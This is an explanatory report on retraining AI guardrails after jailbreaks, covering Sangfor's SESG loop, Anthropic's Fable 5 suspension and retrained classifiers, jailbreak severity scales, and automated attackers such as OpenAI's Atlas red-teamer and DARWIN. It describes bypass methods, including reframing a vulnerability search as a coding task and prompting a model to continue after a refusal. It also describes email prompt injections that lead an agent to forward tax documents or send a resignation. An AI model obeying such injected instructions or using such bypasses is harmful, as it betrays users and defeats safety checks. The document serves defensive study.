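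The retraining seems to have prevented forgetting. F1 on classical Chinese was 96.65 when v1 learned it and 96.24 five versions later, and F1 on the other threats was about as stable. This is better evidence than AdaptiveGuard's sequential test, because Ming and colleagues retested the old threats on every new version. On six public benchmarks of general safety screening, the changes in F1 between v0 and v6 ranged from a loss of 0.2 points to a gain of 3.0, though v4 had temporarily lost about 4 points on one benchmark.

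If a newly trained version has an F1 score below 90 on the new threat, SESG generates new data, and if the second attempt also fails, the blue team takes over. A version that scores at least 95 can be released, provided that its F1 has fallen by no more than 5 points on any earlier threat. In all other cases, the system adds a stage of reinforcement learning. The guardrail answers each training prompt eight times, and the training rewards correct verdicts and penalises missed attacks more than false alarms. Two of the six rounds needed this stage, which raised F1 from 92.65 to 96.65 on classical Chinese and from 93.46 to 98.44 on role-play.

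The release rule compares each version only with the one before it, so a guardrail could lose a few points on the same threat in every round and still pass. This didn't happen between v0 and v6, but a company that ran such a loop for years would benefit from also comparing new versions with the best earlier score. The rule also helps explain why all the scores after training are so high. Ming and colleagues seem to have used the same test sets for release decisions and for their results, and a version that scored below 95 would not have been released.

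### What the 16 hours include

The blue team spends about 2 hours confirming a failure and preparing the description and examples. Generating the data takes about 5 hours, checking and selecting it about 3, and training about 6, so a round takes about 16 hours. The two rounds with reinforcement learning took about 24 hours each. When the blue team did the work by hand, it labelled a new batch of examples, trained on them, inspected the errors and usually repeated the process several times, which took 40 to 90 hours per threat. Ming and colleagues say that SESG takes roughly a fifth of the time. That holds for the slowest manual rounds, but a 24-hour round would be only 40% shorter than a 40-hour manual one. The saving in staff time is larger and more certain, because people work on each round for only about 2 hours.

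The measured time runs from when the blue team begins to confirm the failure to when the updated model is ready. If gambling requests had been getting past the guardrail for three weeks before the bank noticed, the round would still count as 16 hours. The figures also exclude the release review. Ming and colleagues say the pace of updates now depends on how quickly threats surface and pass that review, so the time they measured may be a small part of the total delay.

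Before SESG, the blue team could handle three or four new threats a month. In two months between April and June 2026, 15 threats needed an update and SESG closed 14 of them, about twice the old pace. A threat counted as closed when an updated guardrail passed the release tests. Ming and colleagues don't report how often each attack got through in live traffic afterwards.

### Where AdaptiveGuard flagged nothing

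In Ming and colleagues' test, AdaptiveGuard's detector never flagged two of the threats, the false territorial claims and the dangerous advice. Neither is disguised. Yang and colleagues had tested the detector only on jailbreaks that disguised plain harmful requests, and it caught 95.5% of them. With no flagged examples to train on, AdaptiveGuard had an F1 of 18.80 on the territorial claims and 70.05 on the dangerous advice, while Sangfor's v6 scored above 99 on both.

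On each of the other four threats, the detector flagged 20–60% of SESG's batch. About half of each batch was harmless, so a perfect detector of attacks would have flagged only half, though Ming and colleagues present the detector's result as a weakness. They then let AdaptiveGuard train on the whole batch, including the examples the detector had not flagged. AdaptiveGuard reached 86.35 on gambling and between 92 and 95 on the three disguises, while v6 scored 96.24 on classical Chinese and 97 to 98 on the other three threats. These results overstate how well AdaptiveGuard would perform as an automatic system, because the data existed only after Sangfor's staff had found and described each threat.

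Gambling was an exception, because the detector flagged part of the batch even though the subject was new and the prompts weren't disguised. A detector of unusual prompts can therefore find some new kinds of harm. But a developer can't know in advance which kinds it will miss, and if the detector is the only source of feedback, the developer won't learn about them from the loop.

### Scores on threats not yet in the training data

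Ming and colleagues scored every version of the guardrail on all six threats, so their results show how well it detected each threat while it was training on others. The last column in the table below gives the F1 score that a guardrail would get by blocking every conversation in the test, calculated from the numbers of harmful and harmless cases.

| Threat | Earlier updates on other threats | F1 at v0 | F1 just before its own update | F1 after its own update | F1 if everything is blocked |
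|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classical Chinese | 0 | 72.68 | 72.68 | 96.65 | 69.8 |
| Territorial claims | 1 | 21.56 | 24.62 | 98.98 | 69.4 |
| Dangerous advice | 2 | 60.96 | 70.00 | 99.21 | 82.1 |
| Gambling | 3 | 52.42 | 59.97 | 98.61 | 64.2 |
| Role-play | 4 | 84.13 | 87.33 | 98.44 | 79.7 |
| Mathematical notation | 5 | 57.95 | 68.67 | 97.00 | 62.4 |

Mathematical notation was the threat that went longest before the guardrail trained on it, and about a quarter of the total gain came before that training. The share was 22% for role-play and 16% for gambling. The gambling score rose to 58.05, fell to 55.46 and rose to 59.97 before the guardrail trained on gambling, which raised the score to 98.61. Each version is a fresh training run, and Ming and colleagues don't estimate how much repeated runs would differ, so changes of two or three points may be due to chance. Chance is a less likely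 explanation for the early rise on mathematical notation, because the score increased in each of the last four updates before the guardrail trained on that threat.

Even so, a rise in F1 doesn't necessarily mean the guardrail got better at recognising the attack. Before the gambling update, every version scored lower on gambling than a guardrail that blocked everything, so a version could have raised its F1 just by blocking more.

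Another of the test sets avoids part of this problem. It contains 500 attacks that Ming and colleagues reproduced from a published method based on formal logic, which is close to Sangfor's mathematical notation. There are no harmless cases in it, so precision is always 100% and F1 gives the true positive rate directly:

true positive rate = F1 / (2 − F1), with F1 on a scale of 0 to 1

By this formula, v0 caught 56% of the attacks. The next five versions caught between 55% and 64%, with no steady trend, and v5 caught 63%. Then v6, which had trained on Sangfor's own examples of mathematical notation, caught 86%. One round of training on a related attack therefore helped far more than five rounds on other threats, even though none of the 500 test cases came from Sangfor's traffic.

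The sets reproduced from published attacks in classical Chinese and role-play show the same large gain from related training. The true positive rate rose from 60% to 89% on classical Chinese in v1, and from 80% to 96% on role-play in v5. SESG evidently helps the guardrail catch examples from other sources when they belong to a family it has trained on, but there is much less evidence that it helps with new families.

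More training on known threats may reduce performance on unknown ones. In the role-play round, reinforcement learning raised F1 on all five threats in the training data but lowered it on mathematical notation from 73.19 to 68.67. This is only one case. In the first round, the same stage raised the score on dangerous advice, which was not yet in the training data, by about 2 points. A developer who monitored only known threats would have seen an improvement in both rounds.

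A larger model helped with one unseen threat about as much as the five updates did. Ming and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model on the original data, without any of the six threats, and it scored 69.74 on mathematical notation, against 57.95 for the 1.7-billion-parameter v0. On gambling it scored 47.51, lower than the small model's 52.42. A larger model may be better at recognising a familiar harmful request in disguise, but if a particular company wants to block advice on dice games, someone has to add that to the policy.

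Piet and colleagues' success with weekly retraining and Sangfor's results are both consistent with a guardrail that handles gradual change well but sudden changes of method or subject poorly. Piet and colleagues say that weekly retraining worked because general-purpose jailbreaks evolve slowly, and that it fails when an attack is completely new. Sangfor's threats differ much more from one another, since a request in classical Chinese has little in common with a false claim about a city.

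### Limits of the evidence

Some of the researchers work for Sangfor, and the lead author did the work as an intern there. The threats came from the company's customers, and its own blue team set the boundaries for the training data and helped build the tests. A high F1 therefore shows that the guardrail's decisions match the blue team's judgments, which is what the company wants, but other people might draw the line elsewhere. This also affects the comparison with open guardrails. LlamaGuard-3-8B scored 0.88 on the territorial claims, and although its weakness in Chinese may explain part of this low score, its developers probably never meant it to block such claims. Ming and colleagues have released all nine test sets, so outsiders can check the labels and test other systems on them.

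They describe the six sets from production as harmful conversations that the guardrail let through and harmless ones that it wrongly flagged, with some harmless cases written by the blue team. If they mean v0, this can't be exactly right, because v0 classified many of the test cases correctly. But a set weighted towards the guardrail's failures would still give it worse starting scores than ordinary traffic would. The paper also doesn't explain how the other eight threats that SESG closed fit into the sequence from v0 to v6. If some of these versions were also trained on those threats, that training could explain part of the small gain on unseen threats.

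SESG handles only single requests and single exchanges, which make up most of Sangfor's traffic. It does not cover a user who moves towards a forbidden subject over ten messages, and Piet and colleagues also left such conversations out of their dataset. Neither paper therefore shows how well retraining works against attacks that build up gradually.

The only threat SESG could not block was an attack in a language with little training data. It failed twice, and the blue team took over. Ming and colleagues blame the models that generate the examples, which write poorly in such languages. The same weakness could affect other cases, because proliferation depends on a model that can write convincing versions of the attack. People who speak such a language could keep using an attack long after Sangfor had blocked its equivalent in English or Chinese.

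Each round also has to wait for a person to confirm the failure. Ming and colleagues accept this delay partly because the confirmation protects against poisoning.

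## Retraining after a reported bypass: Claude Fable 5

Sangfor's blue team can decide what counts as a failure without anyone outside the company having to agree. Anthropic was in a harder position in June 2026, when the US government restricted access to Claude Fable 5 three days after its release because researchers at Amazon had found a way past its guardrail. Anthropic maintained that the bypass was close to harmless but retrained the guardrail to block it. The model was offline for nearly three weeks.

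### Training a classifier from written rules

Anthropic calls its guardrails Constitutional Classifiers because their training starts from a constitution, a plain-language list of content to block and content to allow. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) gives an example about chemical weapons. The content to block includes acquiring restricted chemicals, purifying them and scaling up their production, while the content to allow includes common medications, the properties of household chemicals and high-school chemistry.

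A language model trained to be helpful, but not to refuse, then writes requests in all these categories, with harmful and harmless answers to each. The researchers multiply the examples by translating them, paraphrasing them and putting them into known jailbreak formats. They also give the model descriptions of known techniques and ask it for new attacks, including some that span several messages. To limit false positives, they add harmless requests that they collect from contractors rather than users.

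Each round at Sangfor starts with at least 30 real examples, but Anthropic can start with a rule, before anyone has attacked. If a new kind of harm starts to matter, the developers add it to the constitution and generate the data. But the synthetic attacks may not be much more varied than the known techniques they are based on.

The 2025 system had one classifier for prompts and another for answers. At every token, the answer classifier estimated how likely the complete answer was to be harmful, and the system stopped the answer if the estimate passed a threshold. Such a classifier can sometimes stop a jailbroken answer partway through, whereas Peng and colleagues had assumed that a developer could recognise a jailbroken answer only afterwards.

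Anthropic invited 405 people to attack an early version through HackerOne, a company that runs bug bounties. It offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, meaning a single strategy that works on the great majority of harmful questions in a field. The researchers estimated that participants spent more than 3,000 hours on it. Nobody got answers to all ten target questions with even half the detail that an unprotected model would give. One report seemed to succeed at first, but the classifier had flagged the answers correctly. An error in the surrounding software had let up to 128 more tokens through after the flag, so retraining the classifier on that attack would not have fixed the problem.

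The early classifiers refused far more harmless requests than later versions did. Sharma and colleagues then trained improved classifiers to block information on chemical weapons. With these, the system refused over 95% of jailbreak attempts not in the training data, while the model alone refused 14%. The new classifiers raised refusals on real traffic by 0.38 percentage points and the cost of running the model by 23.7%.

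### Lower costs and fewer false refusals

Cunningham and colleagues reduced both drawbacks in the version they published in January 2026. Their final system first checks all traffic with a linear probe, which takes little compute. If the probe's score is high, as it was for about 5.5% of traffic, a larger classifier also reads the exchange, and the system bases its decision on a weighted average of the two scores. The probe can be oversensitive because its flags lead to a second check rather than a refusal. The combination also works well because the two tend to make different mistakes.

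| System | Computing cost (previous generation = 100) | Serious weaknesses found per million attack queries | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 100 | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads question and answer together | 150 | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| A small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| A probe, then a larger classifier (final system) | 3.5 | 5.1 | 0.050% |

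The final system uses about a fortieth as much compute as the single classifier that reads questions and answers together. The improvement in refusals is harder to judge, because Cunningham and colleagues compare their 0.05% refusal rate with the 0.38% reported in 2025, but measured only 0.073% for their own implementation of the previous generation. Much of the difference may therefore come from other changes, such as where they set the threshold. The two intermediate systems also refused slightly less than the final one.

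The evidence of better resistance to attack is weaker than the table suggests. Attackers spent about 1,736 hours on the final system, made 198,000 attempts and found one serious weakness. At the previous generation's rate, they would find between three and four on average in that many attempts, but would find one or none about 12% of the time by chance.

### The safety margin

Those tests concerned chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Fable 5's guardrails also cover cybersecurity, where harmful and harmless requests can look identical. For example, an engineer repairing a software flaw and a criminal exploiting it both have to find it first.

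Anthropic deals with this partly by blocking some requests that it knows are probably harmless. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) calls this the safety margin, which means a request has to look very clearly safe to get through. In July 2026, Anthropic published a list of how it wants the cybersecurity classifiers to handle four kinds of request. "Dual use" means useful for both attack and defence.

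| Kind of request | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Creating ransomware, sabotaging power or water systems | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Authorised break-in tests, finding flaws that other widely available models can't easily find | Block until Anthropic can limit access to people it knows are legitimate |
| Low-risk dual use | Finding flaws that other models or tools can already find | Allow many, but block a large fraction as a safety margin |
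| Benign | Debugging, repairing known flaws, analysing logs | Allow, though the margin catches some |

The margin makes a harmful request less likely to get through when the classifier slightly underestimates its danger. It also makes some jailbreaks less useful, because an attacker who gets just past the guardrail may obtain only something that Anthropic would have been willing to allow.

This protection inconveniences ordinary users. When a classifier blocks a request to Fable 5, a less capable model (Claude Opus 4.8 at launch) answers instead. Anthropic gave Fable 5 a much larger safety margin than any earlier model, and many users complained in the first few days that the safeguards were too broad.

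### From release to suspension

Anthropic released Fable 5 on Tuesday, June 9. The same day, it gave a small number of trusted partners in defensive cybersecurity access to Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards. According to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, called administration officials on Thursday evening about a report by Amazon researchers who had jailbroken the new model. At least five other companies called officials that evening or the next morning.

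On Friday, June 12, officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. The formal order arrived at 5:21 p.m., according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*. The order imposed export controls that barred all foreign nationals inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic employees, from using either model. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone, and Fable 5 was unavailable by about 10 p.m.

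The Amazon researchers' prompts had led Fable 5 to identify a number of software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one. Anthropic shared their report with Katie Moussouris, the head of Luta Security, and *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense* (Willison, 2026) quotes her account of it. The researchers used code with publicly known flaws and code in which they had planted flaws. Fable 5 refused to review the code for security problems, but it cooperated when they presented the work as an ordinary coding task. They then turned the output into test scripts by hand, in several steps.

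### Was it serious?

Administration officials described the finding as a threat to national security. One told Axios that they saw other models differently because none was as capable as Mythos. A source familiar with the government's thinking accused Anthropic of dismissing the jailbreak as isolated instead of fixing it or pausing access. The jailbreak may not have been the government's only reason for acting. *A warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down Anthropic's Mythos model* (Nolan, 2026) also lists reported concerns about unauthorised Chinese access. According to The Decoder's *The US government may be asking Anthropic the impossible by demanding unhackable LLMs*, officials also complained that Anthropic had not waited for a planned government clearinghouse that could have approved the release.

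Anthropic responded by giving the same tasks to other models. It reported that GPT-5.5, Kimi K2.7, its own Claude Opus 4.8 and many other weaker models could spot the same flaws. Every model Anthropic tried, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration of how to exploit one. Moussouris told Axios that the government's response was far out of proportion to the report. More than 100 security experts and technology executives made a similar case in an open letter asking the government to lift the controls.

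Specialists disagreed less about whether a developer can block every jailbreak. The Decoder argues that nobody who works closely with these models would expect a developer to do so, and that what matters is how severe a breach is and how quickly the developer responds. Anthropic suspects that no developer can currently achieve perfect resistance, and expects someone to find a universal jailbreak eventually.

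Anthropic's comparison is good evidence that these particular outputs were of little use to an attacker, but weaker evidence that the bypass was harmless. The researchers used known and planted flaws, which lesser models could also find, so their experiment couldn't show whether the bypass would get Fable 5 to find flaws that only a Mythos-level model can. If the government had evidence that it would, Anthropic hadn't seen it by June 12. The company says the government had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, and that the letter did not explain the concern in detail.

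Well-informed people thus disagreed about how to label the exchange for training. Moussouris argues that defenders need the kind of help Fable 5 gave. If she is right, labelling the exchange as harmful would train the guardrail to block useful work.

### The retrained classifier

Anthropic trained the guardrail to block the behaviour in the Amazon report anyway, working with the government to produce a new classifier. On June 26, the government approved renewed access to Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations. It lifted the export controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned on July 1.

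According to Anthropic, the new classifier blocks the specific technique in over 99% of cases, and in the rest the model may give information that isn't detailed enough to help an attacker. Anthropic also says the classifier flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. It does not say how much more often, or how many attempts the 99% figure is based on. Researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Department of Commerce, tested the safeguards from before and after the update. According to Anthropic's summary, they agreed that the safeguards were extraordinarily strong.

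Peng and colleagues' results make the 99% figure for Anthropic's classifier plausible, but their guardrail did less well on altered versions of the attacks it had learned. The 99% figure covers only one technique, so it gives little indication of how well the classifier would handle the next one.

The increase in false positives makes the figure harder to interpret. Peng and colleagues tried to hold refusals steady after each update, but Anthropic let refusals rise. Part of the 99% may come from blocking more coding requests in general. A company trying to get its model back online might reasonably accept that, but the guardrail could have become stricter without becoming much better at distinguishing attacks from ordinary work.

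It is also unclear how long the retraining took. Eighteen days passed between the order and the end of the controls, but Anthropic doesn't separate the training from the time it spent reviewing evidence with Amazon and the government. Sangfor's figure of 16 hours leaves out the release review, which for Claude Fable 5 involved the government.

Nobody could use the technique on Fable 5 while it was suspended, which prevented one of the usual harms of delay. Suspending a model could be justified when even one successful attack would do unacceptable harm. But it is an extreme response to a narrow jailbreak, since Anthropic says hundreds of millions of people had access to Fable 5.

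### Outside tests

Two outside groups have tested Fable 5, but neither compared the old classifier with the new one. The security company 0DIN collects known jailbreaks and tries them on new models. Hall (2026), in *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11*, reports that 130 of them worked on Claude Opus 4.7, 91 on Opus 4.8 and 11 on Fable 5 on its release day. Hall calls 11 a minimum because the suspension cut the testing short. 0DIN has a commercial interest in the subject, and a count of jailbreaks doesn't show what each one unblocked. Still, the drop from 91 to 11 suggests that Anthropic had become much better at stopping attacks already in circulation.

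FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, ran the other test and published *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) on July 29. Its researchers collected more than 60 publicly documented jailbreak techniques and built software to combine them. They ran 1,000 random combinations and 500 expert-guided ones against each of four models, according to *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap in Frontier AI Model Safeguards* (2026). An attack counted as universal if it worked on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in one of five fields.

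The technical report *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) describes 448 universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 and 249 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, but none for Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. The estimated cost of finding one by random search was about $58 for Grok 4.5, $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and more than $14,200 for the other two. The report treats the last figure as a statistical lower bound, because a search that finds nothing can't give an average cost. If 1,000 random attacks all fail, the success rate of such attacks is unlikely to exceed about 0.3%, but it may not be zero.

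FAR.AI warns that the result does not certify safety, and there is already good reason to take the warning seriously. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, an August 2026 article in AI Frontiers, mentions a universal jailbreak that got GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models with a perfect score, to help with cyberattacks.

FAR.AI's test probably covered the retrained classifier, since Fable 5 had been available for only three days before July. But its researchers were looking for universal jailbreaks, while the Amazon technique was narrow. A model could pass the test and still have many weaknesses like the one that led to the suspension.

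### Letting ordinary biology questions through

The June update made the guardrail block more, and in August Anthropic used the same kind of loop to make it block less. The company had launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked, because legitimate and dangerous research can involve the same steps. To develop captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, for example, scientists isolated the components of snake venom that make blood pressure crash. Blocking the whole subject avoids having to judge such cases, but it also sends a user who wants help reading a blood test to a weaker model.

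*Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that Anthropic rewrote the classifier's constitution over several weeks to describe harmless uses in detail. The company asked experts inside and outside Anthropic to comment on the changes, produced new training data from the revised rules and retrained the classifier. It announced the update on August 7. In Anthropic's own testing, the system switched to a weaker model on biology questions about 85% less often than before.

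Students, doctors and people with everyday health questions should benefit most. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to the weaker model (Claude Opus 5 by August), so Fable 5 isn't yet usable for professional biology research or drug development.

The 85% figure measures convenience more directly than safety. Anthropic checked that the new classifier would still "generally" block harmful and dual-use research, but gives no figure for how often such requests now get through. The omission matters because the company warns that sophisticated attackers disguise dangerous tasks as ordinary research. A developer that relaxes a guardrail around ordinary research should rerun its collected jailbreaks to see whether any of them work again.

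Much better feedback was available for the biology update than for the June one. A person whose harmless question gets a worse answer can see that the system has switched models and has good reason to complain, while a successful attacker has no reason to report the bypass. A developer can therefore expect to hear about false positives much sooner and much more often than about successful attacks. If it simply acted on the most common feedback, its guardrail would tend to become looser over time. Anthropic's use of a written constitution offers some protection against this, because experts can read the proposed rules and object before the classifier learns them.

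### Deciding which reports matter

Many claimed jailbreaks turn out to be minor or false, and the developer has to sort them before deciding what to retrain. Shortly after Fable 5's release, a well-known jailbreaker called Pliny the Liberator claimed to have freed it from its restrictions and published screenshots. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that Anthropic examined the examples and concluded that Fable 5 had not produced some of them and that the rest contained only general information that was already public. Pliny had persuaded the model to continue after it refused, which is possible with nearly every language model, but the separate classifiers were still working. Anthropic also reviewed recent usage and found no sign that anyone had bypassed the classifiers to produce truly dangerous content.

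Outsiders have to trust Anthropic's account of most of this, because the company was judging a complaint about its own product. When Fable 5 returned, Anthropic opened a HackerOne programme for reporting cybersecurity jailbreaks and said it was creating a team to monitor the main reporting channels 24 hours a day. It also began working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners on a common way to rate a jailbreak's severity, so that companies and governments could discuss it in the same terms.

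Anthropic published an early draft in July. It scores a jailbreak on four questions:

- How far does it take an attacker beyond the tools that are already available?
- How many different offensive tasks does it work on?
- How much effort and skill does it take to turn the technique into a working attack?
- How easily can an attacker find the technique?

The scores add up to a Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) level, from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. If the first score is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0. Reviewers can raise the final level if they think the formula understates the danger, for example because there is no quick fix, but they can't lower it. Anthropic promises to start deploying preliminary protections against the most severe class as soon as it has confirmed the severity.

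According to Anthropic's account of the Amazon report, the technique gave attackers nothing new, so it would presumably be a CJS-0. The government would presumably have scored it higher on the first question. A shared scale would have made their disagreement clearer, but someone would still have had to test whether the technique worked on harder flaws.

The first score also depends on what other models can do. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a severe software vulnerability. A jailbreak that let a model discover it in December 2021, when no other tool could, would have been serious. The same jailbreak would score zero today, because every security scanner detects the flaw. This is a sensible way to decide which reports are urgent, but it could mislead as a record of whether a guardrail is improving. If a competitor released an equally capable model with weak safeguards, jailbreaks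 of Fable 5 would get lower scores even though its guardrail had not improved.

In November 2026, the Frontier Model Forum released a similar draft. Kumari's *Explained* lists OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Anthropic among the members of the Forum, an industry body. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* describes four scores from 0 to 3, which cover much the same questions as Anthropic's. The gain in capability again matters most, and limits how far the other scores can move the final rating. The developer should still handle a problem that scores zero through its ordinary policies and security ratings. The Forum is taking comments until December 21 and advises against relying on the system before then.

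A rating also doesn't help with jailbreaks that nobody reports. AI Frontiers argues that the process for disclosing jailbreaks is broken. If so, a developer may be rating only a small and unrepresentative share of the attacks that work.

### Reading flags across requests

A developer can discover some unreported attacks from the failed attempts that came before them. The UK AI Security Institute found that an automated attack could defeat deployed classifiers but triggered many flags in the process, so developers need to review flags across requests as well as judge each request separately.

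A rough calculation shows why this could work. If a classifier wrongly flags 0.05% of ordinary requests, someone who sends 1,000 of them will trigger 0.5 flags on average. If the flags were independent, the chance of five or more would be about 1 in 6,000. An account with 50 flags in a day would stand out, even if each flagged request looked borderline on its own.

False flags are not really independent, though, because a security engineer or a toxicologist may trigger them every day. A large safety margin makes this more common and gives attackers more false flags to hide among. The August update removed most of the fallbacks on ordinary biology questions, which may have made the remaining flags more informative and left reviewers with fewer to read. Attackers can also spread their attempts over many accounts, so the developer has to look for similar requests from different users as well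 as unusual users.

Persistence is worth looking for because it can also make attacks more likely to succeed. In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan launched a public tracker of AI risks. The tracker found that safeguards against chemical and biological misuse weaken under sustained pressure, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*.

A developer can investigate a jailbreak only as far back as its records go. Anthropic requires 30-day retention of customer data for Fable 5 so that it can investigate jailbreaks, and admits that the policy hurts it with customers. If an attacker works slowly enough, the records of the first attempts could still be gone before the last one succeeds.

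## Automated attackers in place of human reports

Real attacks are rare in ordinary traffic, and by the time someone reports one, it may already have done harm. Some developers therefore use an automated attacker, a language model that looks for weaknesses in their own product. It can attack a test copy continuously without harming anyone.

This is particularly useful for agents, because a user may not notice when one goes wrong. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) gives the example of an agent asked to summarise unread emails. One email contains a prompt injection that makes the agent forward the user's tax documents to a stranger. If the summary looks normal, the user has no reason to report a problem.

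### OpenAI's attacker for ChatGPT Atlas

ChatGPT Atlas is a web browser that OpenAI launched in October 2025. In its agent mode, a model reads web pages, clicks and types on the user's behalf. The agent encounters text from strangers in emails, calendar invitations, shared documents and web pages, any of which could contain a prompt injection. Nolan (2025) reports in *OpenAI says prompt injections that can trick AI browsers like ChatGPT Atlas* that, soon after the launch, several security researchers showed that a few words in a Google Doc could manipulate the agent.

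OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train an automated attacker to find such weaknesses first. When an injection works, the attacker gets a reward, which makes it more likely to write similar ones. OpenAI chose this method partly because it can learn from delayed rewards. An attack on an agent may take many steps, and it may not be clear until the end whether the attack has worked.

The attacker can also test an injection before committing to it. It sends a draft to a simulator, which runs the agent on the draft and returns a full record of the agent's reasoning and actions. The attacker uses the record to revise the draft and runs the simulation again, often several times. The record is much more informative than a pass or fail, since it might show that the agent noticed the injection and distrusted it, or that it never read that part of the page. OpenAI doesn't show users the agent's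 full reasoning, so its own attacker has an advantage over outsiders.

When the automated attacker finds a new class of injections that work, OpenAI uses adversarial training, in which the agent trains on attacks that currently succeed against it. The agent learns to ignore the injected instructions and continue with the user's task. OpenAI then releases the new checkpoint, a saved version of the model's weights. When it announced one such update on 22 December 2025, it had already released the checkpoint to all Atlas users.

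In OpenAI's demonstration, the attacker puts a malicious email in the user's inbox. When the user later asks the agent to write an out-of-office reply, the agent finds the email, treats its instructions as genuine and sends the user's resignation to the chief executive instead of writing the reply. OpenAI says the updated agent notices this injection and asks the user what to do, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI admits prompt injection may never be fully solved*.

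The records of successful attacks also help OpenAI improve its monitoring and the safety instructions it gives the model. Reports of attacks by outsiders are still useful, because the company can add those attacks to the loop and have its automated attacker imitate them.

### What OpenAI has shown so far

OpenAI says its attacker can lead the agent through harmful tasks that take tens or even hundreds of steps, and that it found strategies that had not appeared in OpenAI's human red-teaming campaign or in outside reports. This is a good argument for automation, because a loop that depends on reports can't learn from an attack that nobody has reported. But OpenAI doesn't say whether its human red team found strategies that the automated attacker missed, so it is hard to tell whether the attacker could replace human testers or only add to their work.

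The announcement doesn't include attack success rates from before or after the update, or how long the discovery, training or release took. The resignation example is weak evidence of general improvement, because OpenAI had used that same attack to strengthen the agent.

OpenAI compares prompt injection to scams and says the problem is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'", though it hopes to make attacks more difficult and expensive. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (March 2026) adds that the most effective real attacks increasingly resemble social engineering, which manipulates people through persuasion or deceit. Such attacks may be harder to train against, because a persuasive email from an attacker can look a lot like a reasonable one from a colleague.

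Some security experts doubt that this kind of loop deals with the underlying problem. Charlie Eriksen, a researcher at Aikido Security, told Nolan that red teaming can catch obvious failures but that agents need much clearer limits on what they may do and whose instructions they follow. Such limits have an advantage over training because they can work against attacks that nobody has found. If the agent has no access to the user's email account, no injection can make it send a resignation from it. OpenAI recommends using the agent without logging in to websites where possible, and designs it to ask for confirmation before some important actions, such as sending an email.

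Google DeepMind has published its own work on the problem, *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025). Three research systems from 2026 provide detailed measurements of automated loops, although two deal only with jailbreaks.

### DARWIN: an attacker and a guardrail that improve together

In *DARWIN*, Qi, Wu and colleagues (2026) built an automated attacker that keeps a collection of strategies for disguising harmful requests. The attacker expanded the collection from 50 strategies to 200 by gathering published ones and combining or altering those it already had. Each new strategy had to differ enough from the existing ones and succeed at least 80% of the time against a small open model. If a disguise fails, the attacker adds another on top, and it learns which sequences tend to work against the current target.

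The guardrail began as Qwen3Guard, an open model with 8 billion parameters, and trained for 20 rounds. In each round, the attacker had up to 20 attempts to disguise a request so that the guardrail would misclassify it. It did this with harmless requests as well as harmful ones. The guardrail then trained on the original request x and its disguised version x̃, using the same label y (harmful or harmless) for both:

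loss = CE(G(x̃), y) + CE(G(x), y)

G is the guardrail's prediction, and CE is the cross-entropy, which is high when the guardrail gives the correct label a low probability. The first term trains the guardrail to recognise a request in disguise, and the second keeps it accurate on plain requests. The disguised request keeps the original's label, so nobody has to label it. A language model only checks that the disguise has not changed what is being requested.

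Qi and colleagues tested the final guardrail on nine public sets of harmful prompts and compared it with versions trained on the same number of examples but against a less responsive attacker.

| Guardrail | Average true positive rate |
|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard, before this training | 84.7% |
| Trained on a fixed set of attacks | 89.6% |
| New attacks each round, from 100 fixed strategies | 90.3% |
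| New attacks each round, from 200 fixed strategies | 92.5% |
| Growing collection of strategies, without feedback from the guardrail | 91.7% |
| Full system | 95.0% |

Nearly half of the improvement came from training on a fixed set of attacks. Most of the rest seems to have come from training against an attacker that kept adapting to the guardrail's current weaknesses. However, the differences between the last few versions are small, and Qi and colleagues list only one random seed for the training, so chance may explain part of them.

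The harmless training examples greatly reduced false positives. They made up 450 of the 500 examples in each round. The full system let through 80% of a set of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. This fell to 59% when the researchers stopped disguising the harmless training examples, and to 25% when they removed the harmless examples altogether. Even on a set of everyday practical questions, the share let through fell from 98.8% to 81.5% and then to 58.2%. The true positive rate rose in both experiments, so a developer who looked only at that rate would have preferred the worse guardrails. Sangfor's results had suggested that near misses reduce false positives, and these experiments are more direct evidence because the researchers removed the disguised harmless examples.

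Qi and colleagues also tested guardrails on 100 harmful requests combined with 30 attack strategies that they had kept out of the whole process. An early guardrail, from when the attacker had 50 strategies, let through 54% of the resulting prompts, while the final one let through 26%. A guardrail trained against the same 50 strategies throughout let through 49%. This is some of the best evidence so far that a feedback loop can help against unfamiliar attacks, and that a varied attacker helps more than a fixed one.

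This evidence is still limited. The prompts were fixed, so the attacker couldn't revise a prompt that the guardrail had blocked. They were also all harmful, so we don't know how many harmless requests in similarly unfamiliar forms the final guardrail would block. And a defence that misses a quarter of new attacks will not stop an attacker who keeps trying.

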